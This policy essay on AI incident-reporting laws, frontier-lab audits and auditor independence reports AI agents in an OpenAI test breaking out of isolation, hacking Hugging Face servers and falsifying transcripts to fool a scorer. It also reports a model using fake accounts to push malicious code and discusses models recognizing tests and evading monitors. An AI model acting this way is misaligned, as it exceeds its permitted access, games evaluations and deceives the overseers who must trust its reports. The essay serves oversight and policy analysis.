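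Every three months, a large developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows a different schedule only if the new office agrees to it.

The fines are small. For any company large enough to receive one, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, and $3 million is less than 0.6%. Fines for several violations could add up, and bad publicity may cost more than the fines. Even so, a company that would lose months of sales by delaying a model would have little financial reason to fear these penalties. Anthropic's proposal would make fines rise with a developer's global revenue.

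### Reports every six months

Under the state laws, a developer publishes a risk assessment when it releases a model, so the public might learn nothing about a more dangerous model that the developer used internally for a year without releasing. Anthropic's proposal addresses this by requiring a risk report at least every six months, covering every model the developer offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier one it uses internally. The report would estimate the danger that remains after safeguards in each of Anthropic's four risk categories. The proposal would also require a separate report when a developer releases a model that is materially more capable, or less well protected, than its earlier ones.

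Six months between reports is a long time when developers release new models every few months, and Anthropic accepts that reports may need to become more frequent. The gap in the state laws is real, but the details of the rule deserve a close look because Anthropic already publishes such reports, so the rule would be less of a burden for it than for some rivals.

Anthropic proposes California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, counted from when the developer has reason to believe that one occurred. A larger difference from the state laws is that Anthropic would make the theft of a model's weights reportable in itself. All three laws count such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer might have no duty to report it until the stolen model hurt someone.

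### The Hugging Face break-in

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* after working at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and set up a message board. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat.

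On 10 July an agent found working login details exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents could run their own commands on the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test's automatic scoring worked. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

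The three investigators started work a week before OpenAI revealed more about the attack in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, as one of them recalls in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. They published their report on 26 August, 44 days after the end of the period they examined. They did not review OpenAI's investigation, so their work does not show whether the company responded promptly.

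To compare the reporting rules, suppose that OpenAI discovered the attack on 13 July, the last day the investigators examined. The real date may have been different.

| Rule | Status in July 2026 | Report due, if the rule covered the attack | Did the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 28 July | Apparently not |
| New York RAISE Act | Not yet in force | 16 July | Same definition as California's |
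| Illinois SB 315 | Signed two days before the test began | 16 July | Same definition as California's |
| Anthropic's proposal | Not law | 28 July | Probably not |
| OpenAI's proposal | Not law | No deadline given | Unclear |

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
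- A catastrophic risk causes harm. An unsupervised cyberattack can qualify, but the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

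Only the last comes close. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. ExploitGym is a test of hacking, so the exception for tests that provoke deception might not apply. But where agents explained why they wanted to tamper with the records, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue that the tampering neither subverted its monitoring nor made a catastrophe materially more likely. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law missed the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, calls this a mistake.

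A shorter deadline would not have helped, because New York and Illinois use the same definition. California's attorney general did act in other ways, subpoenaing OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026) and suing it in November (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). But both steps came after the attack was public knowledge, and a reporting rule is most useful before then.

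OpenAI has since asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026), though it had opposed the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a federal plan OpenAI published a month before the attack, would require reports of dangerous model behavior, but only in incidents "involving deployed models". A company could argue that an internal test does not qualify, even when some of the agents run on a model that customers also use.

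A better rule would cover near misses. For example, it could require a developer to report whenever one of its models gains unauthorized access to someone else's computer system, even if no one is harmed. The definition of a reportable incident needs to be narrow enough to avoid trivial reports and clear enough to avoid disputes. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks still lacked a settled definition four years later. The access rule is at least narrow enough for an engineer to apply.

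The first report also needs a follow-up. METR thinks a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The state laws let a developer amend its first report but don't require it to. Requiring a short notice within 72 hours and a second report on the causes, perhaps after 60 days, would allow a quick response and leave time to investigate.

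### What companies may keep secret

Some secrecy protects the public, because a report that explained exactly how to get around a safeguard would help attackers. Requiring a company to publish its training methods would also give them to its rivals. The state laws therefore let developers redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

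Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, criticizes similar wording in OpenAI's plan because the categories are broad enough to let the company withhold almost anything. A yearly audit of whether a company follows its own framework would not solve this, since the auditor might not check whether the report was complete. She recommends a fixed list of contents, a confidential full copy for a regulator, and someone to settle disputes over redactions.

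Anthropic's proposal contains a useful test. A reader with only the public report should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen everything. A company can usually remove the dangerous or valuable detail and leave the fact that matters for safety:

| What a company may reasonably remove | What it should leave in |
|---|---|
| Instructions for getting around a safeguard | That the safeguard failed, how often, and whether the company has fixed it |
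| The model's size and training method | Whether the model crossed a danger threshold |
| Where the company keeps the weights and who can reach them | The date and result of the last attempt by testers to steal them |
| Questions from a classified weapons test | Who ran the test and whether the model passed |

An outsider should be suspicious when a company removes a result and not just the method behind it, or gives a reason that does not fit what it removed, such as citing national security to withhold the date of a test. Other warning signs are that a rival publishes the same kind of information without trouble, or that a figure disappears from the report after getting worse for several editions. None of these proves that the company is hiding a problem, but each gives a regulator a good reason to ask for the full text.

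The best evidence comes from someone who has read the full version and is free to comment on it. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report on the break-in, but the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. This reassures readers only about what the investigators saw. Greenblatt (2026) mentions in a shorter post of the same title that OpenAI chose the dates the investigators examined. Their work did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

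Incident reports are even more secret. All three states exempt them from public records laws and plan to publish only anonymous totals and similar information once a year. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, and it keeps attackers from learning about weaknesses before anyone has fixed them. But with so few companies at the frontier, almost any detail could identify one, so an agency that takes anonymity seriously may publish very little. Officials can pass reports to other parts of government, but the laws do not require them to warn other developers who might have the same problem.

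### The limits of whistleblowing

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports, if they are able to take the risk. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

SB 53 forbids contracts and policies that stop covered employees from reporting serious dangers or violations of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act. It also forbids retaliation. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee who made the report monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with directors and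 officers, except those the employee accuses.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the agents' message board might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. But SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, so the company might not have broken SB 53 by keeping quiet about it. Anthropic's proposal would also protect contractors and anyone else who reports in good faith.

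Illinois copies much of California's approach and adds its emergency management agency to the authorities that employees can report to. But the state's *Public Act 0538* appears to contain a drafting error. It keeps employees' reports "under Section 30" out of public records, although the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Illinois should correct this before anyone has to depend on that confidentiality, because an employee who fears exposure may not report at all.

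Anonymity is also hard to maintain in a small team, where colleagues can often guess who knew about a problem. Employees can report only what they have noticed. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and no whistleblower could have warned anyone about them until someone at OpenAI had read some.

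## Auditing a frontier developer

Risk reports, incident reports and whistleblowing all depend on someone inside the company noticing a problem and describing it honestly. An audit sends outsiders in to check. In January 2026, most outside assessments still used only publicly available information and products (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). By November, METR had staff working inside Anthropic and an agreement to assess OpenAI.

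### Evaluations, compliance reviews and audits

A model evaluation measures what one model can do or tends to do under test conditions. A compliance review checks whether a company followed a particular rule, such as California's requirement to publish a safety framework. An audit of the whole organization assesses whether the company has its risks under control across all its models, computers and decisions.

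The difference mattered in the Hugging Face attack. An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol could have measured the model's hacking skill accurately without revealing that OpenAI would run tens of thousands of agents in a test with faulty isolation. A compliance review could have found every required document in place. Auditors examining the organization would have had reason to look at how OpenAI ran its internal tests, though they might still have missed the fault.

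Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a correct finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. They describe four ways it happens:

- The auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier model elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes a setting after the audit, for example by giving the model a new tool or loosening a filter.
- Each component is safe separately, but the assembled system is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as an agent that takes many steps.
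- The public service is secure, but the company stores the weights behind weaker protection. A thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

### From the first claim to the last repair

An audit starts with a list of claims precise enough to be proven false. A company that chooses the claims alone will pick those it can prove, so the auditor needs the right to add claims and decide how to measure them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks it is too early to audit claims about the risk of losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise to verify, and that outsiders should produce new evidence, as scientists do, instead of checking a company's argument. She has a point, since nobody writing a checklist in June would have thought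 to ask whether OpenAI's agents had set up a message board. But auditors can already test claims about who can steal the weights. A sensible audit would check a fixed list and reserve time for questions that arise during the audit.

Next the two sides agree in writing which models, records and people the auditor can access, and what the company may remove from the report. Some material is too sensitive to copy, so a few members of the audit team can read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. If the access agreement is weak, the company can set the limits of the audit alone, as OpenAI did when it chose the dates for the Hugging Face investigation.

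The auditor then reads internal risk assessments, test logs, records of past incidents and the paperwork behind release decisions. The auditor should check the company's summaries against these records, because summaries contain mistakes. In its review of a February 2026 risk report from Anthropic, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The auditor should also examine records of computing use, which can reveal a large training run or an internal system that nobody mentioned.

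Auditors also have to check that the company has given them everything. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling files for the outside evaluator METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious. Anthropic discovered and disclosed the gap itself, but it did so because METR had asked for the files.

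Interviews show whether people follow the written procedures. Auditors learn more by asking several people separately who could have stopped the last release and whether anyone tried. An auditor who meets only the head of safety will learn how the process is supposed to work, but an engineer on the product team may know that the safety team received the final model two days before launch.

Auditors should test each important model with its safeguards on and with them off. The first test shows what an ordinary customer can do, and the second shows what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting around the filters. If auditors test only with the safeguards on and the model refuses to help with a weapon, nobody can tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter is hiding it. Auditors should also repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that they are testing the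 model customers use.

Models used only inside the company need the same treatment, and an auditor who works from the public product list will miss them. They may be more capable than any public model, and internal tools often have broader permissions. Companies can give outsiders access to these models. For the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. In a later progress report, METR (2026) concluded that assessing a whole company periodically looks much more promising for misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) than assessing a single model at its public release.

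A good audit report describes what the auditor examined, what it concluded and why, and what the company removed. The company should be able to correct factual errors but not negotiate the conclusions. After METR reviewed the February risk report, Anthropic planned changes to it. METR published its first review alongside an updated one, so readers could see how METR had judged the original report.

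Many audits end when the report is published, before repairs begin. The auditor should set a deadline for each repair, return to test it, and list the events that would make the audit's conclusions out of date, such as a new model or a serious incident. Brundage and colleagues also want automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as the settings of a public service.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

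Two audits of the same company can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor checked and how much it accepted without checking.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its filters on or off, its written reasoning, and a little internal information about it | Relies heavily on the company's statements, but can catch some honest mistakes |
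| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the internals of key systems, with all safeguards removable; safety documents, decision records and past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeats some of the company's tests and looks for models that hide their abilities, but may well miss fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and any area of concern | Aims to uncover deliberate deception by the company |
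| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the company's systems, computing hardware and decision-making | Can rule out any deception large enough to matter |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. They considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. The two highest levels were not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

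More assurance costs both the auditor and the company more, so a higher level is worthwhile only where a wrong conclusion would do great damage or the company has a strong incentive to cut corners. Frontier development in a race seems to meet both conditions. The recommended levels are therefore a compromise with what auditors can do today. They leave a serious gap, because an AAL-2 audit still assumes that the company is mostly honest. That assumption may be acceptable when the company invited the auditor in, but it would be a poor basis for an agreement between rivals who suspect each other of cheating. AAL-4 is meant to provide "treaty-grade" confirmation for such agreements.

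### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that rated the danger of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

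An auditor can accept a conclusion and still reject the argument for it, just as an inspector can agree that a driver got home safely on an empty road without approving the car's faulty brakes. But safety that comes from a model's limits lasts only until a more capable model arrives. In a separate study, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

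The October review was more limited than an audit. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. In May it agreed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automating research, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own tests and by the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had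 already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These reviews suggest that Anthropic's conclusions have been better than its arguments. They also show the value of an auditor that collects its own evidence, since a reader with only Anthropic's case to judge would have had reason to reject a conclusion that was probably correct.

### Embedded evaluators

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It compares the team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

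OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. Spreading the work across four groups brings in more kinds of expertise and makes OpenAI less dependent on any one group's judgment. But a problem that falls between two scopes may be no one's responsibility, unless one assessor has the job of looking at the whole company.

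| Arrangement | Access | What the company may redact | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of the report | Anything | Anthropic could veto it |
| METR's study of faster AI research at Anthropic, August to October | Eleven weeks with internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Any non-public information | METR published, and could disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them |
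| METR's team inside Anthropic, announced in October | Close to an employee's | Narrow categories of sensitive information | METR, with no veto for Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four assessors, announced in November | An agreed scope for each | Confidential information | The assessors, but OpenAI can ask for delays |

A company without a veto over an auditor's conclusions can still limit what the public learns. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This aim is reasonable in a race, but the public has to trust METR's judgment, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible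 interpretations.

METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Any audit contract should allow at least this. Cotra would go further and have evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Her proposal conflicts with commercial secrecy, though giving a regulator a confidential full copy would help here too.

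### Testing the claim that a model's risk is low

If a developer claims that "the risk from this model is low", the auditor first has to make the claim testable. A testable version might be "Over the next six months, the chance that this model causes a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions is below 1 in 1,000." The parties would also have to define "catastrophe", perhaps by using the threshold in California's law.

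In a simple version of the argument, three things must all happen for the model to cause a catastrophe. It must be able to carry out a harmful plan without being noticed, it must be inclined to do so, and the company's safeguards must fail to stop it. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more detailed, with eight main claims, but it relies on the same three ideas. The percentages here are invented:

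| Step | Developer's estimate | Evidence needed to accept it | Finding that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do serious harm covertly | 10% | It fails hard sabotage tasks with all filters off, even after specialists try to draw out its full ability | It completes such a task and the monitors notice nothing |
| If able, it is inclined to | 5% | Its conduct is good in varied tests and in records of real use | It behaves worse when it appears to believe that nobody is testing it |
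| If it tries, the safeguards fail | 10% | The safeguards stop at least nine in ten realistic attacks that auditors stage without warning | The safeguards stop only half, or some agents work with no monitoring |

Multiplying the three gives 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is half the limit, so the claim holds. Any finding that more than doubles one of the estimates, while the others stay the same, would overturn it. If the safeguards stopped only half of the staged attacks, the risk would rise to 1 in 400. If a new version of the model could certainly do serious harm covertly, the risk would be 1 in 200, five times the limit, even if nothing else had changed. METR saw this weakness in Anthropic's case, which depended most on what the models could not yet do.

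The estimates also have to be consistent with each other. A model that can hide a plan from its developer is probably better than average at evading monitors, so the auditor should test the safeguards against the most capable attacker available. Staging the attacks with a weak model would overstate how well the safeguards work.

Monitoring coverage does fail in practice. The headings of Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* include "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". An auditor who learned of such a case would need to know how long it lasted, what the agents could reach, and why nobody noticed sooner. One brief lapse need not overturn the claim, but it would if the company could not show that it was monitoring its other agents.

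### The limits of an audit

**Too few auditors.** METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, has a team inside the company, investigated OpenAI and is now one of its assessors. Its eleven-week study of one question at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or 27.5 person-weeks. Studying four risks on that scale at each of six companies, twice a year, would take about 29 people. Even if a thorough audit took five times as much work, fewer than 150 people could do it. The industry could easily afford that many, but they are hard to find because the people best able to examine a frontier model are also the people developers want to hire. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and combining specialists from several organizations. This would help supply skills that exist outside AI companies, such as computer security, but would do less to supply experts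 in misalignment, a much younger field. The shortage may soon get worse, because the six signatories of the Accord all have to hire an auditor by the end of 2026.

**Models that recognize tests.** A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can pass an audit and still be dangerous. METR (2026), which reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, disagreed with the report mainly about this possibility. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better when researchers examined them, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test.

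Test results can be much weaker evidence if the model recognizes that it is being tested. If a model behaves well in *n* independent trials, an auditor can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3/*n* of similar tasks. After 3,000 clean trials, that means fewer than 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognized 90% of the trials as tests and behaved well for that reason, only 300 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. Auditors rarely know how many trials a model recognized. They can look for signs of recognition in its internal activity, and they can study records of real work, which contain no tests. Both methods need the deeper access of AAL-2 or above.

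Much of what outsiders know about models' motives comes from the reasoning that models write down before they act. Investigators learned from this reasoning that the agents in the Hugging Face attack recognized it as unethical. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. It adds that no other method can yet fully replace reading models' reasoning.

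Developers can make this worse through training. If a grading system scores the written reasoning, the model may learn to write what earns a good score and hide the rest. Mowshowitz's headings also mention such grading pressure at Anthropic. An auditor should ask how the company trained the model before relying on its written reasoning, because clean reasoning is weaker evidence if training rewarded the model for producing it.

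**Audits can lag behind releases.** Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July. METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days after that date and its review of the research section 113 days after it. By then, the company may have already replaced the model under review. Shorter audits would reduce the delay but would also find less. Embedded evaluators are a better solution, because they already know the company when a new model arrives and can concentrate on what has changed. An auditor who accepts that risk is low because a model failed a sabotage task can also state in the report that this conclusion lapses as soon as any of the company's models passes the task.

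## Keeping the auditor independent

An evaluator that works in a developer's offices learns a lot about the company but needs its permission to stay. It may soften a harsh report to be invited back, even if nobody asks it to. Auditors of factories and public companies face the same temptation. A randomized trial in India measured how much this temptation distorts their reports and how far a regulator can correct the distortion.

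### Five questions about any checker

Five questions cover most of the ways in which a developer, or anyone else, can influence a checker:

- Who selects it? A company that can choose will be tempted to pick the most lenient candidate, a practice known as auditor shopping.
- Who pays it? A checker that lives on a client's fees has a reason to keep the client happy.
- Who can dismiss it? The threat can work without anyone using it. For an AI evaluator, losing access amounts to dismissal.
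- Who controls publication? A veto, a long delay or a heavy redaction can hide an honest finding.
- Where will its staff work next? People who hope for a job at the company may not want to embarrass it.

Evaluators have tried to set rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations, publishes AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment rules don't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and that the standard cannot address evaluators' fear of losing future access. If he is right, an evaluator could meet the standard while negotiating for a job at the company they were evaluating.

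An auditor that refuses developers' money still needs other funders, and they have interests too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how board members, former employees and charitable funders connect many evaluators to each other and to the AI industry. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits and whose founder led the work on AI Assurance Levels, is one example of mixed interests. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), its funders include an AI insurer, which could gain business if audits became normal, and employees of frontier developers, who may own shares in those companies.

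*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on extreme risks from AI. A donor who fears a catastrophe could push an evaluator to overstate risks, just as a developer could push it to understate them. None of these ties proves that a particular report is biased, and METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's risk reports. Measuring bias requires comparing auditors' reports with the truth.

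### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to have a yearly private audit since 1996. Auditors were supposed to measure pollution on three visits a year and send the results to the state regulator, but the plants chose and paid the auditors. The average plant paid about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

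Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test another system, randomly dividing 473 plants into two groups for 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who selected the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant | A central pool, at 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year |
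| Could the plant replace the auditor? | Yes | No |
| Who received the report? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator |
| Who rechecked the readings? | Nobody, until a secret comparison at the end | Engineering colleges, which rechecked a random 20% without warning |

In the second year, auditors in the new system also earned more for accuracy. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The trial did not restrict where auditors could work afterward.

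Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particles in the air, but 59% of the independent readings were above it. The auditors reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, but only 19% of the independent readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so their incentives seem to have mattered more than their character.

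Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Honest reports probably had most of their effect at the dirtiest plants because those plants were the most likely to face a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

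Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so the trial had no comparison group for that change.

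The old system had safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Those rules failed while plants chose and paid their auditors and nobody rechecked the auditors' work.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The trial gives good reason to expect biased results when developers choose their own auditors, but its 80% improvement can't be assumed to carry over to AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. If only four evaluators can audit a frontier developer and one is lenient, a random draw will still pick the lenient one a quarter of the time. The developer could also stay on good terms with all four, knowing that each will probably audit it again.

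AI audits are also harder to recheck. Two honest teams with the same instruments should get similar readings from a chimney, but they may disagree about whether a model would act against its developer. Rechecks suit tests that another team can repeat, such as whether a safeguard blocks a set of dangerous requests. Broader judgments have no reliable answer to compare with, so a bonus for accuracy would reward auditors for agreeing with whoever did the recheck.

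Auditors of AI companies also take longer to learn their job. METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic, while a Gujarat auditor spent about a day at a plant on each visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors must first learn a client's business, assignments should last longer than a year. But longer assignments would also give auditors more time to become friends with the company's staff, which could make them less independent.

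An auditor in a small market has more to lose from a ruined reputation, because it has few possible clients. But Duflo and colleagues warn, based on recent American experience, that concern for reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

### Credit raters and accountants

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, since the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite research on one agency where the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt more accurately than the team that dealt with customers. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. In another study, the ratings of an agency paid by issuers differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Both studies fit the pattern in Gujarat, though neither was a randomized trial.

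The best-known failure in accounting is Enron, an energy company that collapsed after hiding its losses. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. In 2002 Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put auditors of public companies under a private nonprofit board. The board decides who may audit, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also restricted the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. A similar restriction would matter for AI if consulting firms such as Accenture, which already evaluates Anthropic, become regular auditors.

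The 2002 reforms reflect what Congress was willing to pass, so they are limited evidence of what keeps auditors honest. They did not change who hires the auditor, and they left out compulsory rotation, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had testified for it. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

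### Choosing and paying AI auditors

Several American proposals would license private verification organizations. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in July 2026, it would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers. Under most of these plans, the developer would still choose and pay its verifier.

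Shopping for auditors can produce misleading results even if every licensed auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors each have a 10% chance of missing a serious fault, and their mistakes are independent. A company that has to accept the first verdict gets a wrongly clean report 10% of the time. If it can quietly try all five and publish the most favorable report, it gets a wrongly clean one 41% of the time. Licensing more auditors would make this worse, unless companies had to disclose every audit they commissioned.

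Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Both checks would be useful, but Anthropic lists this arrangement only as an option, so a developer might still choose its own evaluator. One version of its plan would partly make up for this by letting an agency block a developer's further releases if its evaluator was not disinterested enough or had too little time or access.

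Auditors assigned at random still depend financially on the developer if the developer pays them. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. If six companies each paid $10 million, the fund would have $60 million a year, enough to spend $400,000 on each of 150 auditors. Thorough audits of all six companies might need about that many.

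The fund would need protection from its contributors. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run it, but they would ask the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to start it. A company could stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a harsh report, but a compulsory levy would prevent that.

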